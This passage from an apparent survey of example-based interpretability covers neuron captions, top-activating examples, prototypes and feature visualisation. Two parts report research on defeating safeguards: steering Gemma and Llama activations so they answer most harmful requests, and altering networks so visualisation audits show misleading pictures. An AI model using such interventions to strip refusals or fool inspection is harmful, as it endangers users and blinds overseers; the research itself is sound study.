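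The 70% is an average of the levels at which people accepted the sentence, so they can accept it at lower levels too. Someone who accepted it at 50%, 70% and 90%, but not below 50%, would average 70%. People therefore accept a generic when well under 95% of the category has the property, but take it to mean that nearly all of the category does. This gap disappeared when the sentence included "most". In four studies with 665 participants, Cella and colleagues found the same gap for invented groups of people as for invented animals.

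These participants weren't judging AI models, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But the same risk seems to apply to neuron captions, because readers can take a caption based on a pattern in a few chosen examples as a description of everything the neuron does.

Researchers still disagree about why people accept generics. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) contrasts theories based on how useful the statement is with theories based on how the feature is distributed across categories. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* discusses another proposal, that a generic covers all normal members of a category. Male birds are normal but don't lay eggs, so "birds lay eggs" must cover a narrower group, such as mature female birds. A neuron's caption also needs a defined range, but people usually don't state one.

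One easy improvement is to write captions in the past tense and name the dataset, as in "the Quora questions that most activated this neuron were about songs". In *Generics in science communication*, participants judged generic scientific conclusions to be more generalisable than past-tense ones, but less credible.

### The inputs that most activate a unit

The simplest way to choose real examples for a unit is to run a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each input and look at the inputs with the highest activations. These are extreme members of the class, and even if they share a pattern, that pattern may not be what the unit detects.

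In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated individual neurons in a language model. The model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

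Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets and showed annotators sets of ten. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with random weights), or randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or randomly chosen ones.

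| Sets of ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The result for random directions is at least as damaging, because nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons to have its own meaning. So a clear pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is very weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern.

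Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences in space. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences on one topic form clusters. The sentences furthest out in any direction often come from the same cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so a simple classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy from the lists of numbers alone. Changing the dataset changes which cluster lies furthest out.

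Outliers explain only part of the effect. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%. The annotators also contributed some error, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

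Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the datasets wouldn't be enough. When they compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the top ten sentences in a pooled list would all come from one dataset, hiding the pattern in the other.

Looking at the full range of activations helps more. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each neuron's activations into five equal bands and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. In the Quora data, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 27.8% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Across all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs showed a consistent pattern. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT have a stable relation to particular words. But most of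 the relations found in one dataset don't hold in the others.

Whoever controls the model can also influence which examples appear. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) showed that retraining an image network can change which natural images activate a unit most strongly while barely changing the network's accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the top images would see real photographs with correctly measured activations but could still misjudge the unit's role.

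### Prototypes and criticisms

An obvious response to the two-group problem is to show more of the class. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines prototype explanations as a series of examples that characterise a class of the model. It lists MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016. This method selects prototypes that together resemble the dataset, then adds criticisms, which are real inputs that the prototypes represent badly.

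MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections. It needs a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two inputs. For n data points x and m prototypes z, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x, x′) − (2/nm) Σ k(x, z) + (1/m²) Σ k(z, z′)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The middle term makes the discrepancy smaller when prototypes resemble many data points, and the last term makes it larger when prototypes resemble each other. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the input that lowers the discrepancy most.

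To choose criticisms, it compares how similar a data point x is to the data and to the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x′) − (1/m) Σ k(x, z)

The prototypes underrepresent inputs like x if w(x) is large and positive, and overrepresent them if it is large and negative. The method picks points where w(x) is far from zero as criticisms, with an extra term that keeps the criticisms different from one another.

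Suppose a class contains 60 photographs of dogs on grass, 30 of dogs indoors and ten of dogs swimming. To keep the arithmetic simple, let similarity be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The squared discrepancy is then the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. With three prototypes, the best choice is two dogs on grass and one indoors:

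(0.6 − 0.667)² + (0.3 − 0.333)² + (0.1 − 0)² ≈ 0.016

Picking one photograph from each group would give about 0.127, which is much worse, so the prototypes include no swimming dogs. The value of w is 0.1 for swimming dogs, −0.067 for dogs on grass and −0.033 for dogs indoors, so the first criticism is a swimming dog.

This solves the problem of the hidden group if the similarity function separates the groups and someone asks for enough examples. But the calculation doesn't use the classifier's scores. If similarity depends only on the pixels and the classes come from human labels, a network that recognises dogs by their ears gets the same exemplars as one that relies on grass. To explain a model, the calculation has to use it, for example by sorting the photographs according to the model's answers or comparing them through its internal activations. Even then, the examples show which inputs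 the model groups together, but not which of their features it used.

### Networks that compare inputs with prototypes

Prototype networks make the examples part of the model. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe one such network, ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its patches with prototypes for each class:

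1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, with one vector for each patch.
2. For each prototype, which is also a vector, ProtoPNet finds the closest patch and records the squared distance d.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7.
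4. It adds up the similarities with learned weights to get a score for each class.

People can't view a prototype vector directly, so ProtoPNet's training procedure projects each prototype onto real data by replacing it with the vector of a patch from a training image. The user then sees that patch. Other prototype networks keep the learned vector and display it using a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images.

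If a network in the two-group example had a single prototype for the class and training put it halfway between the groups, at (0.5, 0.5), a decoder would show a blend that matches no member. Projection would move the prototype to a real member, at (1, 0) or (0, 1), but then no prototype would represent the other group. ProtoPNet reduces this problem by learning ten prototypes per class. Projection also changes the network's calculations so that they use the real patch, whereas most methods pick examples after training and leave the model unchanged.

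The decoder can also distort decoded prototypes. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, warn that a viewer may blame the classifier for blur that comes from the decoder. They studied reconstructions of individual images from an ordinary classifier's layers, but decoded prototypes have the same problem. To address it, they train a reference network with the same architecture only to reproduce its input. If the reference network's pictures are equally blurred, the blur isn't evidence about the classifier. They also point out that building prototypes into a classifier constrains its design and can make it less accurate.

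A real patch avoids distortion but can still be ambiguous. Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. One prototype for the white pelican shows part of the bird's neck and beak, and a viewer can't tell whether the network is matching the white neck, the orange colour or the shape of the beak. For another prototype, taken from a spotted catbird, the network responded mainly to the dotted texture, along with contrast and shape. It therefore rated a patch of a different colour as highly similar, although people would probably look for something green.

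To find out which visual features matter to a prototype, Nauta and colleagues altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and measured how much its similarity to the prototype fell. This explains a single image and, like LIME, relies on artificial inputs. To explain the prototype in general, they average the falls over all the training images, weighting each fall by the image's original similarity to the prototype. Suppose changing the hue lowers the similarity from 4 to 2 in one image, while nine other images have a similarity of 0.1 that doesn't change. The plain average fall is 0.2, which makes hue look unimportant only because the prototype is absent from most images. The weighted average is (2 × 4)/(4 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.6.

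### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning, a method from May 2026, applies a similar idea to language models without changing them. It divides a model's activation space, the space of possible activations at one layer, into regions and anchors each region on an activation that the model actually produced. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the model on a stream of text and record its activations at the chosen layer, shifted and scaled to a common centre and length.
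2. Set a distance threshold, for instance the 10th percentile of distances between pairs of activations in a sample.
3. If a new activation is within the threshold of an existing exemplar, add it to that exemplar's region. Otherwise, make it the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a whole batch of activations has created no new region.

The threshold determines how finely the activations are divided into regions. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, setting it at the 10th percentile produced 203 regions, while setting it at the 1st percentile produced 20,295. Each exemplar comes from a particular piece of text, and each region also has an average activation.

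AxBench, a benchmark for language models, tests how well a method detects 500 concepts from activations. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means that every text with a concept ranks above every text without it. In the results released with the method, Exemplar Partitioning scored 0.881. The strongest dictionary-based method scored 0.911 using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. Exemplar Partitioning needed about a thousandth as much data as comparable autoencoders. A revised version of the paper reports a score of 0.937, above the autoencoder's and close to the 0.946 of classifiers trained on labeled examples.

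A good detection score doesn't show that the model uses a region to produce its output, but an intervention provides better evidence. In versions of Gemma and Llama trained to follow instructions, some regions contained only harmful requests. Researchers replaced the part of each activation that lay along the averages of those regions with the corresponding part from harmless regions. At layer 14, this raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0% to 88% in Gemma and 91% in Llama, in a test with 32 requests per model. At the layers where harmful and harmless requests separated most cleanly, the share reached only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama. Clean separation between groups of examples is thus a poor guide to where a model's behaviour can be changed. The real examples served to identify the regions, but the intervention tested those regions using their averages instead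 of the exemplars.

The exemplars depend partly on the order in which the texts arrive. For example, three activations might lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with a threshold of 1. If they arrive in that order, 0 becomes an exemplar, 1 joins it and 2 starts a second region. If 1 arrives first, it becomes the exemplar and the other two join it, forming a single region.

In a test on Gemma, researchers rebuilt the partition five times with the same data in different orders and matched up the regions. They compared the matched regions' averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two averages point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.8 on average for the fifth of regions that looked most reliable from their size and tightness, and about 0.6 for the fifth that looked least reliable. Small, dense regions tend to reappear when the order changes because any member is a good stand-in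 for the rest. The boundaries of large, evenly filled regions may be arbitrary.

A region's exemplar can also be as ambiguous as the pelican patch. At a coarse resolution, a region tends to collect activations that share their strongest feature. A French sentence containing "rouge" might be the exemplar of a region for the colour red that also contains English sentences, and a reader couldn't tell from the exemplar alone that the language is irrelevant. A finer threshold would split the region by language, but then no single region would stand for red.

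The choice of text matters here as much as it did for BERT. With the same threshold at layer 20 of Gemma, conversations produced 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and computer code 42. Someone who built the partition from code alone would have no exemplar for much of what the model does in conversation. The stopping rule can't detect this gap, because it checks only whether the current stream has stopped producing new regions.

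A large distance between a new input's activations and the nearest exemplar shows that the collection has no good example of that input. In a partition built from a large collection of mostly English text, random strings of tokens produced activations further from any exemplar than ordinary text did, and Bulgarian Wikipedia fell in between. The distance is only a partial warning, because it doesn't show what the model will do with the input and can't be measured until someone supplies the input.

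## How is an example of a class synthesised?

An exemplar can be synthesised instead of taken from a collection. A neural network is a formula, so anyone who has its weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change its score for a class. Adjusting the pixels to raise that score, hundreds or thousands of times, turns an arbitrary starting image into one with a very high score. This procedure is called activation maximisation, and the image it produces is called a feature visualisation.

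### Climbing the score

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method for units in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. They first considered showing the real samples that activate a unit most, but someone would have to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. Since nothing limits the search to existing samples, they looked instead for

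x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, and "arg max" means the input that makes it largest. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on length, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger and larger. The steps are:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
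2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η∇h(x), where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

This search can stop at a local maximum below the highest possible score. For example, a toy model might compute the score max(x1, 2·x2), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Starting from (0.9, 0.1), only x1 affects the score, so the search raises x1 to 1 and stops at a score of 1, although 2 is possible. If the starting points are spread evenly over all possible inputs, a quarter of the searches end this way.

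Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the best result. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern with similar activations. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated that unit and not the others. In larger networks, however, some units responded to several quite different patterns.

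### From units to classes

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the classes of their photograph network. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

x* = arg max S(x) − λ‖x‖²

S(x) is the score for the class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, which stood for the average training image because they had subtracted that average from all the data. They added the average back at the end.

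A linear model, S(x) = w·x, can be solved by hand. The gradient of the whole expression is w − 2λx, which is zero at

x* = w/(2λ)

With w = (3, −1) and λ = 0.5, the synthesised example is (3, −1). A search that starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5 moves to (1.5, −0.5), then (2.25, −0.75), then (2.625, −0.875), halving the remaining distance each time. Doubling λ halves both coordinates of the example, so its direction stays the same.

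The exemplar of a linear model is therefore a picture of its weights. Those weights are also the gradient at every input, so a gradient heat map for any single case shows the same weights, and the generic and instance-specific explanations differ only in scale. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so the two explanations can differ completely.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score instead of the probability because a search can also raise the probability of a class by lowering the scores of other classes. With the earlier scores of 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for cat, a small rise in the dog score increases the probability of dog by 0.115 times that rise, and an equal fall in the wolf score increases it by 0.102 times that fall. A search on the probability would thus gain nearly as much from removing signs of a wolf as from adding signs of a dog. When Simonyan and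 colleagues tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear. *Feature Visualization* suggests the pictures may also be less clear because optimising through the softmax function is harder.

Maximising a class's score doesn't show what distinguishes it from similar classes. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) got almost indistinguishable pictures for Indian and African elephants by maximising scores. In a preliminary test, maximising probabilities gave distinctive patterns. Someone who wants to know why the network chose one elephant over the other probably needs to maximise the probability.

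### Why the result looks like noise

In a large network, the search described so far usually produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns, partly because small changes to many pixels add up. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of their values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 50. If the signs vary from one pixel to the next, the change looks like noise.

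The design of image networks makes this noise worse. Many layers shrink the grid of activations by skipping positions or merging neighbours, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* suggests that this is an important part of the explanation, but says that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. It also connects the noise with adversarial perturbations.

The network gives the noise a high score, so the search has succeeded, but the noise is a poor guide to what the network responds to in ordinary photographs. Every remedy therefore restricts the search to images more like natural ones, and the remedies differ in where the restriction comes from.

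### Penalties, transformations and waves

The simplest remedy is a smoothness penalty. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the second row is better unless the first raises the score enough to offset its larger penalty. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because these are sharp differences too. They remain in use, and *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations.

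Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so the search maximises the average score over many versions of it. This lowers the score of patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Suppose a unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1 along a row of 100 pixels. An image with the same alternation scores 100, but shifting it by one pixel changes the score to −100, so the average over the two positions is 0. The same shift would barely change a broad shape. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.

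Olah and colleagues also changed how they represented the image. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. They optimised the coefficients of these waves rather than the pixels. Coarse waves are much stronger in natural images, so they scaled the waves to let the coefficients for all frequencies start at a similar size. If a coarse wave is multiplied by 10 and a fine wave by 1, the gradient for the coarse wave's coefficient is 10 times as large, and each unit of change in that coefficient has 10 times the effect on the image. A plain gradient step therefore changes the coarse wave 100 times as much.

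Fine detail still appears under this scaling if the gradient keeps pushing towards it. The highest-scoring image also stays the same, but the search reaches only a nearby peak in the score, and scaling changes which peak that is. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also restricts the result.

### MACO

The Fourier method works badly on newer, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On average, these pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than real photographs.

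Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks and troughs fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of natural images and optimises only the phases. Fel and colleagues chose phases because experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, whereas Olah and colleagues used about a dozen.

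To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 classes and gave them to six other classifiers. For one version of ResNet, those classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20% to 64% of the Fourier pictures. The researchers also showed 174 people visualisations of a class, followed by two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy would get the higher score. People who had seen MACO pictures chose correctly more often than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualisation.

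Making the pictures look natural lowered their class score. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant regions, the score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real images of the class. They also warn that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum of waves to reveal a spurious feature. For example, if a classifier recognises fog by the absence of fine detail, MACO can't produce an image without that detail, because its magnitudes are fixed. At best, it can move the detail to where it doesn't lower the score.

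### Generator networks

A much stronger restriction is to let a second network draw the picture. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search then changes the code instead of the pixels:

y* = arg max h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

G(y) is the image the generator produces from the code y. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on real images. The resulting images looked far more realistic than earlier synthesised ones.

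A realistic picture may reflect the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout, and the pictures for the altered classes came out shuffled, wrongly coloured or blurred to match.

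This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose whole objects and natural colours on everything. But these alterations were very large and affected every image in a class, so the generator may still add smaller things that usually accompany an object, such as grass around a lawn mower. There are two other reasons for caution. The pictures were best when the classifier was the network whose features the generator had learned to turn back into images, and got worse for other designs. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, although they had chosen their settings by picture quality.

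Newer methods use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) steers such a model by optimising a text prompt. Other methods study diffusion models themselves. For example, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises a diffusion model's internal features, starting each search from an image already steered towards the feature.

### The case for optimisation

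Searching a dataset gives natural images with less effort, but Olah and colleagues justify optimisation on the grounds that it separates the causes of an activation from its correlates. A photograph contains everything that was in front of the camera, whereas an image optimised from noise gains only what raises the activation, because the gradient is zero for anything that doesn't affect it.

*Feature Visualization* gives examples of units whose optimised images suggest a different feature from their top photographs. The photographs for one unit show baseballs, but the optimised image suggests that it may respond to stripes. Another unit may detect animal faces or only snouts, and a third may detect clouds or only fluffiness. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) likewise uses synthesised images to avoid the confounders that come with a dataset search.

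Optimisation can also show that something that often appears with an object matters to the network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activation space that stand for concepts such as "boat". It compared vectors trained with a classifier to vectors based on segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The images optimised for the classifier-based vectors showed more water with the boats, more road with the cars and more grass with the horses than those for the segmentation-based vectors. The study used the recipe of Olah and colleagues, which restricts the image fairly weakly, so the backgrounds probably came from the vectors.

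Nguyen and colleagues make a similar inference about lawn mowers. They write that if a synthesised lawn mower stands on grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. This inference needs a weak restriction on the images, but theirs was one of the strongest available. Their pictures came from a generator trained on natural images, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so the generator could have supplied the grass itself.

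### Several facets of one unit

An optimised image can isolate one cause of a unit's activation and still mislead, because the unit may have other causes. In one example from Olah and colleagues, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had an upward curve, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit most supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

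To measure how similar two images are, they calculate how strongly each pair of channels is active together:

G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

The sum runs over all positions p in the image, and aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. Each image has its own table G of these sums. The search maximises the activations minus the cosine similarity between the tables of every pair of images. The sum doesn't record where things are, so moving the same stripes to another corner doesn't count as a difference.

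For another unit, the method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. No single image could have represented that unit, and Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to explain. However, rewarding the images for differing from each other can add features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. The method also may not divide the examples as a person would, for instance into footballs and golf balls.

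Real images can provide the variety instead. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found diverse examples in a dataset and started a separate search from each. An earlier method clustered the network's activations for the training images and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Olah and colleagues expect dataset-based methods to separate facets more naturally but to help less in predicting what a model does with different data.

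### How a prior brings the companions back

Each of these restrictions is a prior, an assumption about which images are probable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that subtracting a penalty λR(x) from the score is equivalent to assuming that images occur with probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). A more realistic prior contains more of the correlations found in real images, and these can end up in the exemplar.

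Suppose x1 measures how much an image looks like a boat and x2 how much water it contains. The model's score is x1 alone, so w = (1, 0). Let the prior be a Gaussian (normal) distribution in which both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Its covariance matrix Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its density is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so the search maximises

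w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x

The gradient is w − Σ⁻¹x, which is zero at

x* = Σw = (1, 0.8)

The exemplar of a boat contains plenty of water, although water doesn't affect the model's score. The image (1, 0), a boat without water, scores 1, the same as (1, 0.8). But its penalty is 1.39 rather than 0.5, because boats without water are rare under this prior.

Using the penalty 0.5‖x‖² from the linear example is equivalent to setting the correlation to 0. This gives (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x1 matters. The difference is larger with the earlier weights, w = (3, −1), where the uncorrelated prior gives (3, −1) and the correlated prior gives (2.2, 1.4). The second exemplar has a large positive x2 even though increasing x2 lowers the model's score for the class.

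Weakening the prior doesn't help in this example. Halving the penalty changes the exemplar for w = (1, 0) to (2, 1.6), which has the same proportion of water to boat. The realistic prior has put back the correlation that optimisation was supposed to remove. A search through real data has the same problem, since images with x1 = 1 have an average x2 of 0.8. Anyone who suspects that the water appears only because of this correlation can easily test this by removing the water from the picture and running the model again.

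Zhou and colleagues regard closeness to natural images as part of what makes an explanation good. Instead of one best image, they want a set of images drawn with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. They prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. Their method uses a diffusion model for p(x) and nudges the image towards a higher activation at each denoising step. They tested it on 100 features learned from the activations of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and matched the activation levels across methods. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clear a concept the images conveyed, four human raters gave their method 2.92 on average and MACO 1.92.

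In the boat example, with β = 1, the average of this distribution is again (1, 0.8). This average correctly describes the images in which the feature is active, but not what the feature responds to. Ratings of clarity don't distinguish between the two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

### VITAL: matching instead of maximising

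Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximising altogether. They look for an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real images:

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different image.
2. Run them through the network. For each channel in a few chosen layers, sort the activations at all positions from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
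3. Start from a random image, sort its activations in the same way, and compare the two lists position by position. The loss is the average squared difference, summed over the layers.
4. Change the pixels to lower the loss, with small penalties for roughness and large pixel values.

For example, a channel with four positions might have sorted reference activations of 0, 1, 1 and 6. An image that repeats a pattern might give 0, 4, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 9, 16 and 1, so the loss, which is their mean, is 6.5. Activation maximisation would reward the repetition, whereas VITAL penalises it because real images contain the pattern once.

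Sorting discards the positions, so the loss doesn't measure how the parts of an object fit together. This may explain why VITAL has trouble with complicated scenes such as ambulances, and why its Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, to measure how recognisable the pictures were. The table shows how often CLIP's first answer was the correct class for pictures from five networks. The real photographs include only those that had been classified correctly and that CLIP could compare with the same class names.

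| Network | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The visualised networks correctly classified 90% to almost 100% of the VITAL pictures but only 9% to 66% of the MACO pictures. MACO raises the score of the target class without keeping the others low, so a network can assign the picture to another class. ResNet50, for example, classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place.

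These figures look very different from the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported for MACO. The two teams used different networks, judges and image sizes, so the size of VITAL's lead depends partly on the test.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to do three tasks. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture fitted it. In the second, they rated how well pictures of an inner unit matched real image patches that activate it. In the third, they described a picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the hidden class name. VITAL did best on all three tasks. It got far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods, and its median similarity in the third task was more than 0.2 higher.

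The second task favours VITAL, because its pictures are built to resemble such patches. The third is fairer, but it tests whether people can name the class, which they could also do from a photograph. In a further study, 42 people predicted which image would activate a unit more, as in the MACO study. For inner units they were right 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO, and for classes 100% and 93%. These gaps are much smaller than in recognition, and the study covered only nine inner units and four classes.

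The main doubt about VITAL is how much its images depend on the model. To synthesise an example of a class, the standard version compares activations in the earlier layers and doesn't use the weights that turn those activations into a class score. If two networks shared those layers but one based its dog score on ears and the other on grass, VITAL would produce the same image of a dog for both.

To address this, Görgün and colleagues can weight each activation by its relevance to the output, using layer-wise relevance propagation. They do so by default for inner units. When they tried it on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap and the colour of its spores remained. The picture became harder to read but closer to what the network used. They describe this as a trade-off, and their main class pictures favour readability.

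The reference images have a strong influence too. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition rate for the images synthesised for ResNet50 fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 itself still recognised 99.9% of them, so its accuracy did not reveal the contamination.

### How much real data each method borrows

The table ranks the methods from least to most by how much they take from real images, not counting what the model learned in training.

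| Method | Real data used |
|---|---|
| No restriction | None |
| Smoothness penalties and random transformations | None directly, though people choose the settings by looking at the pictures |
| Fixed length | One number, the average length of the images |
| Penalty on length, starting from the average image | The average training image |
| Fourier parametrisation | The correlations between colours, and a scale for each frequency |
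| Fixed magnitudes (MACO) | The average strength of every wave |
| Generator or diffusion model | A second network trained on a large collection of images |
| Matched activations (VITAL) | Activations from about 50 images of the class or unit |
| Real exemplar | The entire image |

Tagade and Rumbelow call their optimisation method, Prototype Generation, "data-independent". The term can apply only to its search, because the model's weights always come from data.

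The order of the generator and VITAL is debatable. A generator draws on far more images, but they cover every class and mostly provide general information about what photographs look like, whereas VITAL draws on images of the class it is explaining. If every boat in the training data is on water, a generator may add water because the two appear together in its own training images, while VITAL's loss directly rewards any activation that water produces in the reference images. Relevance weighting reduces this second effect, but only to the extent that the relevance scores correctly identify the activations the network used.

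## Do synthesised examples show how a model treats real inputs?

Anyone with access to a model can confirm that it gives a synthesised exemplar a high score, but this doesn't show that the same features produce high scores for real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue that feature visualisations are an unreliable guide to how a model treats real inputs. They support this with sabotaged networks, a measurement on an ordinary network and a set of theorems.

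### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. To show that this is possible, they altered Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during a visualisation search, and a switch controlled by the detector. For photographs, the altered "feather" unit responds to feathers as before. During a search, it passes on the activation of a different unit, so the finished picture might show a donut. The picture can be almost anything, including the Mona Lisa in one version.

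Altering every unit in the last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The small loss came from the detector, which was wrong 0.5% of the time. The detector's task is easy because the search starts from random noise and never produces images that resemble photographs.

A network can also be altered without a detector. Synthesised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra units that respond only to activations above the natural range. The images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, but the network's accuracy did not change.

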